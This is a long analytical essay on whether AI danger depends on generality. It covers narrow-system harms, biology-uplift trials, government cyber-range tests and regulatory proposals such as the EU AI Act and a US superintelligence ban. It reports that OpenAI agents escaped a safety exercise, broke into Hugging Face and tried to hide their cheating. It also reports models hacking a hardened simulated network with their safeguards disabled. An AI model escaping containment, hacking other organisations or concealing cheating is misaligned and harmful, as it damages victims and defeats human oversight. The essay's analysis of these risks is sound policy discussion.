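The computer scientist Cal Newport drew a different lesson from the escapes of 2026. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he responded to Anthropic employees who had said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He wrote that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible, and that larger language models would not be nearly enough. He dismissed the hope that models will design better models as a story futurists have told since Good's paper in the 1960s.

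Newport worries about how companies behave when they believe the story. That summer, AI agents from an OpenAI experiment had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By his account, OpenAI took a common kind of agent, which millions of programmers use with few problems, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran many copies with poor containment to get a good result on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental driverless cars onto a motorway, hoping that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects more such "cyber mayhem" and thinks that ordinary research safety measures would prevent it.

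If this account is right, OpenAI was at fault, but its negligence explains only how the agents got their opportunity. As with Wiener and Samuel, two people can agree about who is to blame for an accident and still disagree about whether the machine is dangerous. Newport's description also counts against the view that only strong AI can escape its owners. If a common product with a few additions can break into another company, a brief and local loss of control requires neither superintelligence nor AGI.

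The age of Good's idea is no argument against it either, since people imagined flying machines for centuries before anyone built one. Newport's point about scale is stronger. Agents that broke into a company to raise a test score had no obvious reason to stay there, and their success is little evidence about whether any machine could hold out against people determined to remove it. His view that common-sense precautions would be enough can be tested. If laboratories improve containment and the escapes stop even as agents become more skilled, he will have been right that carelessness was the cause. If agents keep escaping containment that competent engineers thought was sound, carelessness will no longer be a sufficient explanation.

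## How much harm narrow systems can do

The AI agents that got into other organisations' systems in 2026 ran on general-purpose models. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that much narrower systems can also be dangerous. It complains that the debate over AGI gives people an excuse to ignore AI safety. Nobody agrees on what AGI is, and it seems a long way off, so people find it easy to put aside any danger that depends on it. Yet a malicious expert who wanted a new biological weapon would need only a model that is good at biology. Transformer thinks a narrow model would also be enough for large-scale hacking, or for helping an amateur to build a dirty bomb.

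According to Transformer, loss of control is an exception because it does depend on AGI. This is a bigger concession than Carlsmith made, since a system could meet his three conditions without being AGI.

Something with only one function and no intelligence can do enormous harm. A gun is one example. Another is NotPetya, a self-spreading program that wiped computers in companies around the world in 2017. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. It is harder to say how much AI contributes to the harm in a particular case, and whether a more general system would have done more damage.

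### Poisonous molecules

A program for designing medicines is a very narrow AI system, but Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) showed in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that such a program could also propose poisons. Their work began as a thought experiment and became a computational proof, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022) reports that the program could, within hours, design thousands of molecules at least as toxic as the nerve agent VX.

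The experiment harmed nobody, because the molecules existed only in a computer, and their toxicity was a prediction. To turn one into a weapon, somebody would have to make it in quantity and release it among people, and this is the step most likely to fail. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objected that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents without AI inventing more. The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo supports his point. The cult had money, trained chemists and a sufficiently poisonous molecule, sarin, which German chemists had discovered in 1938. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but most of the people exposed survived.

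The drug-discovery program could have been more dangerous if it had been more general. It could only propose molecules, which is the step in a chemical attack where an attacker needs the least help. An attacker can ask a general-purpose assistant about the other steps too.

Specialised biology models have since produced larger designs. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo, a model trained on genomes, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. About 300 designs yielded 16 working viruses. Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data. The experiment supports Transformer's argument better than the poison experiment does, because biologists built the designs and some of them worked. However, choosing, building and testing them took skilled biologists, so the case fits Transformer's malicious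 expert and provides little evidence about amateurs.

### A market, a tax office and a missile alarm

Narrow systems can also cause harm that nobody intends. Three cases often come up in arguments about AI, although only one involved AI in the strict sense of a program that learns from data or works out for itself how to reach a goal.

On 6 May 2010, an American fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The SEC and the CFTC, the federal regulators that investigated, found that the firm had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and sold them on to one another within seconds. These trades raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster, although hardly any new buyers had arrived. The Dow Jones index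 fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, with much of the drop in a few minutes. Then the futures exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. About a quarter of an hour later, most shares were back at ordinary prices. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, some of them at a cent a share.

The selling program followed a fixed rule and did not learn. Some of the high-speed programs may have used statistical models, but the spiral did not depend on them. A London trader later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, so the selling program may not have been the only cause. Five seconds without trading gave buyers time to return, which kept the sudden fall from becoming a lasting one. A program that used more information about markets might have stopped selling when the price collapsed. But if many firms relied on the same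 general-purpose model, they might all make the same mistake at once.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did far more harm, and it did involve AI. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for childcare benefit by the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications but got no explanation of the scores, which invites automation bias. The authority then stopped payments and demanded back whole years of benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over faults as small as a missing signature. It wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents. Many fell deeply into debt, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

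It is uncertain how much of this the model caused. Officials found many of the victims without a risk score, by investigating whole childcare agencies. The authority demanded full repayment because it read the law strictly, and the courts upheld that reading until 2019. If parents had had to repay only the amount in error, a bad score would have led to some paperwork and a bill of a few hundred euros for most of them. A more general system could have read a family's file and distinguished a missing signature from fraud, but it could also have let the same officials pursue many more families under the same rule.

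In nuclear early warning, the potential harm was much larger and the actual harm was nil. Bundy's moonrise and geese have several successors:

- In November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live screens of the American air defence command. Fighter aircraft took off before staff established that no missiles were coming.
- In June 1980, a faulty chip that cost less than a dollar caused the same command's computers to report hundreds of incoming missiles.
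- In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

None of these systems was AI in the strict sense. An alarm could have led to nuclear war only if everyone able to question it had let it pass, and each time someone stopped it. Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He was using general knowledge about war that the satellite system lacked. The danger would have been far greater if the system had made the final decision, and giving the system slightly broader knowledge might have reduced it.

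In all three cases, the machine's narrowness was part of the problem, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that danger rises with generality. It also makes these accidents poor evidence about what more capable AI will do, since two of them needed only a fixed rule or a broken part. They are better evidence about the safeguards around a machine, such as a five-second pause or an officer with the time and authority to doubt the machine.

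### Indirect paths to catastrophe

Even the Dutch scandal, the worst of these cases, came nowhere near ending a civilisation. But Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that ordinary AI can contribute to an existential catastrophe by making other dangers worse. They borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, something that raises the chance of such a catastrophe or weakens people's ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity directly but could lead the warring states to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones.

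The table below sets out their main paths. The weakest links are not part of their paper.

| Starting point | Chain of causes | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry over AI | States fear falling behind, tension grows, and a war between great powers leads to the use of nuclear or biological weapons | Competition over a technology has to turn into armed conflict |
| Programs that choose what people see online | Provocative posts spread, people become misinformed and hostile to one another, and society responds badly to a pandemic or climate change | The programs have to be a main cause of the hostility |
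| Automated surveillance | Governments gain knowledge of their citizens and power over them, and a repressive regime becomes permanent | The regime has to survive indefinitely and leave no free societies outside it |
| AI for molecular biology | Malicious people find it easier to design a pathogen and cause a pandemic | Somebody has to do the laboratory work |
| Energy used to train AI | Emissions rise and the climate warms further | AI's share of emissions has to be large enough to matter |

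Most of these paths begin with narrow systems, such as face recognition or the software that orders posts on a social network, and these are AI in the strict sense. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call AI a "general purpose technology", meaning that it has many uses across the economy, as electricity does. A technology can be general-purpose in that sense even if every system built with it does a single job.

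The paths differ a good deal in strength. The path through energy use is weak by the paper's own figures. The paper cites an estimate that training one language model emitted 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, as much as 125 round-trip flights between New York and Beijing. The world emits more than 30 billion tonnes a year, so a hundred such models would add about a millionth to that. Later models use much more energy, but they would have to use vastly more to cause human extinction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen themselves describe the path through pathogens as speculative.

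Researchers have tested one way that social media feeds might do harm, by increasing political polarisation. In a 2023 study, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. Users saw different material, but their political polarisation did not measurably change. In a 2025 study, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down X users' feeds for about ten days. This shifted users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. An effect of that size could matter if it built up over years across a whole country, but it could also fade in a week, and neither experiment was long enough to show which would happen.

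Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate how likely any path is, and they leave out most of the ways AI could reduce existential risk, such as by helping people prepare for disasters. They therefore show that these paths exist, but not that present AI makes a catastrophe more likely overall. A real risk factor can also be small. If the chance of nuclear war in a given year were 1% and rivalry over AI raised it by a tenth, to 1.1%, the increase would be well worth preventing, but most of the danger would exist without AI.

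Generality would probably increase the danger from propaganda and pathogens, since one general-purpose model can write in many languages and answer questions about many subjects. It would add less to the danger from surveillance, because recognising faces doesn't require language or broad knowledge.

### One blow or many

Indirect harms could also combine. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how an AI catastrophe might happen. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that destroys humanity or its prospects, as the paperclip machine does. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a further shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. She compares the second kind to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up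 to a major effect.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI spreads through homes, offices and governments. Faked videos and personalised propaganda make public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, surveillance becomes routine, and automation eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.
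2. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at the same time.
3. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable. People who no longer trust the news or one another riot.
4. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
5. Civilisation does not recover.

The last step of the scenario is the weakest. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its prospects for good. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can spread, but economies and supply chains recovered, and the last step depends on their not recovering. Interconnection also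 lets one region send help to another.

The second step has a different problem. The hypothesis holds that a modest shock could be enough to cause collapse once society has become fragile, but a simultaneous attack on power grids across three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The scenario would be better evidence for gradual harm if an ordinary blackout set off the collapse.

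Kasirzadeh also discusses the objection that nobody can track so many small effects or predict their combined result. She answers that the complexity makes her account more realistic than the paperclip story, and that monitoring could detect warning signs. She adds that researchers still have to build the models and check them against historical data. Until they do, the accumulative hypothesis describes a possible mechanism, and there is no good way to estimate its probability.

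The scenario is only partly an argument about narrow systems. No single application in it poses an existential threat, and none is a superintelligence. But much of the damage is done by AI assistants and agents, which are general-purpose systems. Some of them keep up a conversation with each person and adjust their persuasion to the replies. A version with only spam, face recognition and trading programs would be less alarming and closer to the world of 2015.

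### Amateurs in a laboratory

The claim that expertise in one dangerous subject is enough can be tested more directly in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading chatbots of summer 2025 without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

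Four people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbots often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Much of the work depends on skills such as keeping cells free of contamination, which people learn more easily by watching someone than by reading instructions.

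The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results slightly favoured the chatbots. In the cell culture task, 69% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and people with chatbots got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial help).

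Chatbots made a much clearer difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, and on some tests those with access scored close to or above human experts. Access made no significant difference to long written answers about virology. The two studies suggest that the models of the time were better at supplying knowledge than practical skill.

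Neither study directly tests Transformer's claim about an expert with a strong biological model, because the participants were novices using general models. Experts already have the practical skill and can spot a wrong answer, so the same model might help them more. The results do count against the idea that a knowledgeable program is enough to make anyone dangerous, which is closer to Transformer's remark about amateurs and dirty bombs. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case, since the models, and people's skill in using them, have kept improving.

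Newer, biology-specific systems such as Biomni Lab reportedly make far fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing laboratory instructions, tasks the general chatbots did badly. This seems to favour narrow expertise, although a system built for a specialised purpose can still depend on a general model. Biomni, which its developers introduced in 2025 as a "general-purpose biomedical AI agent", works by connecting a language model to specialised tools and databases.

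### An attack on a simulated company

For hacking, the strongest evidence comes from general-purpose models, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests on simulated company networks. AISI reported that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulation with weak defences, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with hardened defences and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken in without human help.

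| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. AISI had not seen this in its earlier simulations. Such work looks more like research than running through a list of known tricks, and it is hard to imagine a program with only one narrow skill doing it.

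*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several features of the test that made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' standard protections. Automated software defended the network, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services, unlike most company networks. The result therefore does not show that these models could break into any particular company. It is still a large gain in eight months, since no model had completed even the weak simulation before April.

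The harm outside the laboratory has so far been less dramatic. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September 2026 security agencies had not yet seen attacks rise in step with the record number of software fixes. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was describing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap, freely available models with software written for testing a company's defences. These tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the centre said that they gave a typical attacker no new abilities and that none of the exploited weaknesses were new. The immediate damage comes from models that are probably much weaker than Astra, used against organisations that have neglected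 basic precautions.

### A dangerous skill inside a general model

Transformer expects the first large-scale dangers to come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". Although it may miscount mugs in a picture, Astra does not fit that description because it is as strong in mathematics as in hacking.

Transformer uses "narrow" both for single-purpose systems, like the program that proposed poisonous molecules, and for a dangerous skill among the hundreds that a general model has. Several of its examples concern general models. It mentions the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which may have played a part in several suicides, and the damage that AI's command of language has done to translators' work. GPT-4o is a general-purpose chatbot, and the language models that compete with translators can also write computer programs. These examples support the claim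 that AI can do serious harm without being AGI, but not the stronger claim that a single-purpose system would have been enough to cause that harm.

It is not settled how much a skill like hacking depends on a model's other abilities. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and its hacking ability came from training in programming, reasoning and acting autonomously. If that is typical, a developer who builds a model to be good at programming will also get one that is good at hacking. The effect does not seem unique to Anthropic. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations, AISI concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

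Millidge (2026), in *Thoughts on Claude Mythos*, gives more credit to specialised training. On this view, models gain expert skills in a field mainly from practice on well-designed tasks whose answers a computer can check, and much less from being made larger. If so, other developers, including those who release their models freely, could copy the skills fairly soon. The danger would then be closer to Transformer's picture, but would not fully match it, because specialised training starts from a model that can already read, write and program.

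People have also built narrow hacking systems. In 2016, DARPA held a contest for machines that found and repaired software flaws without human help. The winner, Mayhem, then came last in a competition against teams of human hackers. It worked only on programs prepared for the contest, and it could not have read a company's documentation or written a tool for an unfamiliar system. Ten years separate Mayhem from Astra, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of generality. A fairer test would be to train a small model only on security work, using today's methods, and try it on Zero Energy.

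The distinction has practical consequences even if the small model does well on that test. A company can keep a program that designs toxic molecules on one computer and let a few chemists use it, because few other people have a reason to want it. Millions of people want a model that writes software, so if the model can also hack, that skill is distributed with it. Safeguards can make the model refuse harmful requests, but they don't remove the skill, as AISI found by switching them off. An attacker can also use the model's other abilities. After breaking into a company with its help, the attacker can ask it to read the stolen documents, identify the valuable ones and draft the ransom demand.

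## Proposals and laws that restrict general or autonomous systems

A rule about AI has to specify which systems it covers. It could apply to systems that act on their own, systems that can do many things, particular uses, particular dangerous skills, or any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Each choice reflects a view about what makes AI dangerous. A rule limited to autonomous systems would not cover a program that only proposes poisonous molecules, and a rule limited to general systems would not cover an armed quadcopter.

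### Tools that only answer

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI without autonomy. He was criticising the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Under his definitions, quoted in *Tools versus agents*, both kinds of system first calculate which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains the calculation to a person, including what else the action would probably cause. If asked to prevent human suffering, either might come up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases, but a tool's user could reject the first.

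Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes his argument that the program isn't trying to maximise anything and so has no reason to trick anyone. He thought AGI could work the same way and that people should expect it to, so his proposal didn't limit generality.

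The essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will turn tools into agents because agents are more useful. For example, drivers would rather have a car that drives itself than one that gives good directions. Human approval is also slow. If a person takes up half the time of each financial trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading, so a rival who removes the person has a large advantage. In chess, teams of a person and a computer once did well because the person chose among the computer's suggestions. Gwern says that from about 2007, the person's mistakes increasingly decided these teams' games.

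Gwern also argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study and which experiment to run next can learn faster than one that can use only what it is given. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

The argument from usefulness has held up well, since companies sold language models as chatbots first and as agents soon afterwards. Karnofsky's definitions help to explain why this change was easy. They separate the calculation from what happens next, which is why he thought programmers could nearly always choose the tool version. The same separation lets programmers replace the explanation of a plan with a command that carries it out.

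The argument from intelligence is less relevant to danger. Many of the "actions" Gwern lists happen inside a computation, such as focusing on one part of an image. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, chose which question to ask the doctor next, which improved its diagnoses but did not let it treat patients. A regulator could similarly allow a program to choose its own data but not to spend money.

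A tool that only gives advice can still do harm. Thousands of drivers following the same directions may jam a side street, even though each of them chose to turn. A summary may omit the one drawback its reader would care about. And a user who wants a poison will read the tool's proposal for one and approve it.

### Scientist AI

Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, could play the part of an agent. This suggests that a tool may learn to behave like an agent from its training data, even if nobody gives it a way to act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system called Scientist AI that is meant to avoid this problem.

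Scientist AI would have two parts. One would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. Bengio and colleagues fear that training a model to imitate or please people can give it goals of its own. Scientist AI would instead be trained to explain the world. If a website claimed that a bridge was safe, for example, the system would have to explain why somebody had written that, and the bridge being safe would be only one possible reason.

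The proposal restricts only agency and allows a great deal of generality and intelligence. Scientist AI could also partly solve the problem of slow human approval by checking the work of other systems. For example, if a company's agent tries to delete old files, Scientist AI estimates the probability that this would cause serious harm, and a simple rule blocks the deletion if the estimate exceeds a limit that people set in advance.

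The company in this example still has an agent, and software now makes the final decision about the files. This arrangement depends on accurate estimates, including for actions unlike any the system has seen. Someone could also turn Scientist AI itself into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and having another program carry out each answer. The 2025 paper is a research plan and reports no working system, so it gives little evidence about how well the approach would work.

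### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre takes a different view of what to restrict. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the most acute danger lies where high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence meet. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks. He would allow systems that lack one of the three, under lighter rules:

- A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow.
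- A limited personal assistant may be general and autonomous but not very capable.
- A system that only answers questions may be general and highly capable but passive.

Aguirre would enforce the distinction partly through the courts. The developer of a system with all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm the system caused, even if the developer had been careful. The law already treats owners of wild animals this way. Liability would also be joint and several, so all the companies responsible for the system would be liable and would have to settle the shares among themselves. Executives could face criminal charges in some cases. A developer could return to the ordinary standard, under which a victim has to prove fault, by showing that the system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

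Aguirre does not think lawsuits are enough to prevent large-scale disasters, because a company that had destroyed civilisation would never have to pay damages. He therefore also wants licences, with stricter requirements for more capable systems, and two caps on computing power. The first would limit the total computation behind any output to 10^27 operations, which would limit how capable AI could become. The second would limit the speed of any system to 10^20 operations per second, which would help with Norbert Wiener's worry about machines too fast to interrupt.

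Aguirre acknowledges that computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Computing power also becomes a worse proxy over time. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that needed 10^27 operations one year would need only about 10^25 five years later, and the cap would no longer stop it.

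Two of Aguirre's footnotes limit the scheme further. In one, he concedes that pushing hard on any of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. This is close to Gwern's argument. If a customer can turn a chatbot into an agent in an afternoon, it is unclear whether the chatbot still counts as passive. In the other footnote, Aguirre suggests that an AI expert in virology should probably face stricter rules "even if narrow and passive". The exception is sensible, but it means that the three properties do not cover every system he considers especially risky.

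He would also allow developers to combine simpler components into a general, capable system, as long as people can monitor and understand how the parts work together. He credits this idea partly to Eric Drexler, who set it out at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Inspectors would have to examine the whole system, as with Drexler's services.

### The European Union's two sets of duties

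The European Union's AI Act imposes some duties based on a system's intended use and others based on how general a model is.

The first set applies to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits. Providers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data and keep records. They must also design the system so that a person can override it and stay alert to automation bias. The rules cover a program that only scores benefit claims as well as a much broader one. The Dutch tax authority's model is a good example of the systems they are meant to cover, because it gave officials scores without explanations.

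A system in one of the listed areas can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it performs only a "narrow procedural task", such as sorting incoming documents, because such a task has little influence on decisions. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

The second set of duties applies to general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Their providers must supply technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider can argue that its model is an exception.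 The European Commission can also add models below the threshold, and autonomy is one of the factors it can consider.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The high-risk duties were also due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

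In December 2026, the provider of a large chatbot has duties under the Act, but a government buying a new benefits model cannot yet rely on such duties. Lawmakers might have chosen the opposite order if they had gone by the harm AI has already done. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to benefits models during the delay.

The Act leaves out some of the systems that earlier warnings described. It does not cover AI used only for military purposes, such as a missile alarm or an armed quadcopter, or systems developed solely for scientific research. It also would not have covered the selling program in the 2010 market crash, which followed a fixed rule that people had written and so was not AI in the Act's sense.

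### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement referred to the attack on Hugging Face, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and tried to hide their cheating.

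According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence in two alternative ways. The first covers any system that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks or in most domains, and the second covers any system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. Only the first requires generality by definition. A system with a few decisive skills could meet the second, though it may be hard to disempower humanity without many abilities.

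The first definition does not require autonomy either, although autonomy is central to how Sanders explains the bill. In an interview in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), he asked whether people really want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". The bill would also ban a machine that surpassed people at most tasks but only answered questions. Karnofsky would have called that machine a tool, and Aguirre would call it passive.

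The reach of the first definition depends heavily on its wording. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By that standard, a model such as GPT-6 Astra might already be illegal. The later wording, as Stan reports it, sets a higher bar, but a court would still have to decide which tasks to count and which people to compare the machine with. Researchers have not agreed on either point.

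The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would ban not only superintelligence but also systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to deceive people, to change the system's own functions, to get around restrictions to hack into computers, to automate AI research or speed it up greatly, and to "uplift" work on designing biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

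Several of these abilities can belong to a narrow system. A poker program that bluffs can deceive humans, at least on a literal reading, and a program that designs nerve agents would help someone make a chemical weapon. The bill describes these abilities as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. That is an odd reason to ban the nerve-agent program, which is dangerous because of the nerve agents, whether or not it leads to anything more intelligent.

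Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw existing models. The sponsors said in a press release that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", and one such ability is enough for a ban. The ban also covers possessing or funding such a system, and the criminal penalties, up to 20 years in prison, apply to recklessness as well as intent. Reason is right that this is hard to reconcile with a law supposedly about superintelligence. This breadth would be less of a problem if the bill were openly meant to ban hacking and weapons-design abilities, but then its title would be misleading.

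The bill would also pause work on "advanced AI", which it defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems. In Europe, the same threshold triggers testing and reporting requirements.

The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) opposes the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a response to its announcement. He supports a new AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, perhaps of several years. But he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far and would guarantee that the United States falls behind. He also considers the bill naive about how hard it is to measure AI's abilities, and too concerned with hypothetical risks at the expense of current ones.

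Marcus preferred wording by Aguirre that would let work continue on "narrowly-scoped AI tools" and on systems significantly below the leading models in programming, hacking and autonomy. Developers could build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after satisfying a capable independent authority that they could control them. This leaves a way to lift the restriction without another act of Congress. Measurement would remain a problem, because the authority would still have to decide how general and how autonomous a system was. The authority would also need to be competent, or a company could win approval with a convincing report.

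His complaint about hypothetical risks applies better to the two definitions than to the precursor traits, because AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers. The ban would begin in one country, but the sponsors also want the United States to seek international agreements on superintelligence.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill, but Fortune considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. A similar bill in Britain is also unlikely to pass. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the non-profit ControlAI drafted it and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law. Both bills are therefore better evidence of some politicians' fears than of future law.

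### Weapons and human decisions

Rules on autonomous weapons depend on who makes a decision, and hardly at all on how general the system is. The US Department of Defense's directive on the subject, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A very simple machine can meet that definition.

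US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use. Some defensive weapons are exempt from this review, such as operator-supervised guns that protect a ship from incoming missiles. The operator may not have time to judge each missile, so the important human decision is when and where to switch the gun on.

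The officials who apply the directive have a lot of discretion in deciding what counts as "appropriate." The directive also excludes mines and cyber operations, so it does not cover an AI agent that attacks an enemy's computer network, however little a person supervises the agent.

The United States and China have addressed the same question in talks between their leaders. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi and Donald Trump may have reached a broader understanding when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement.

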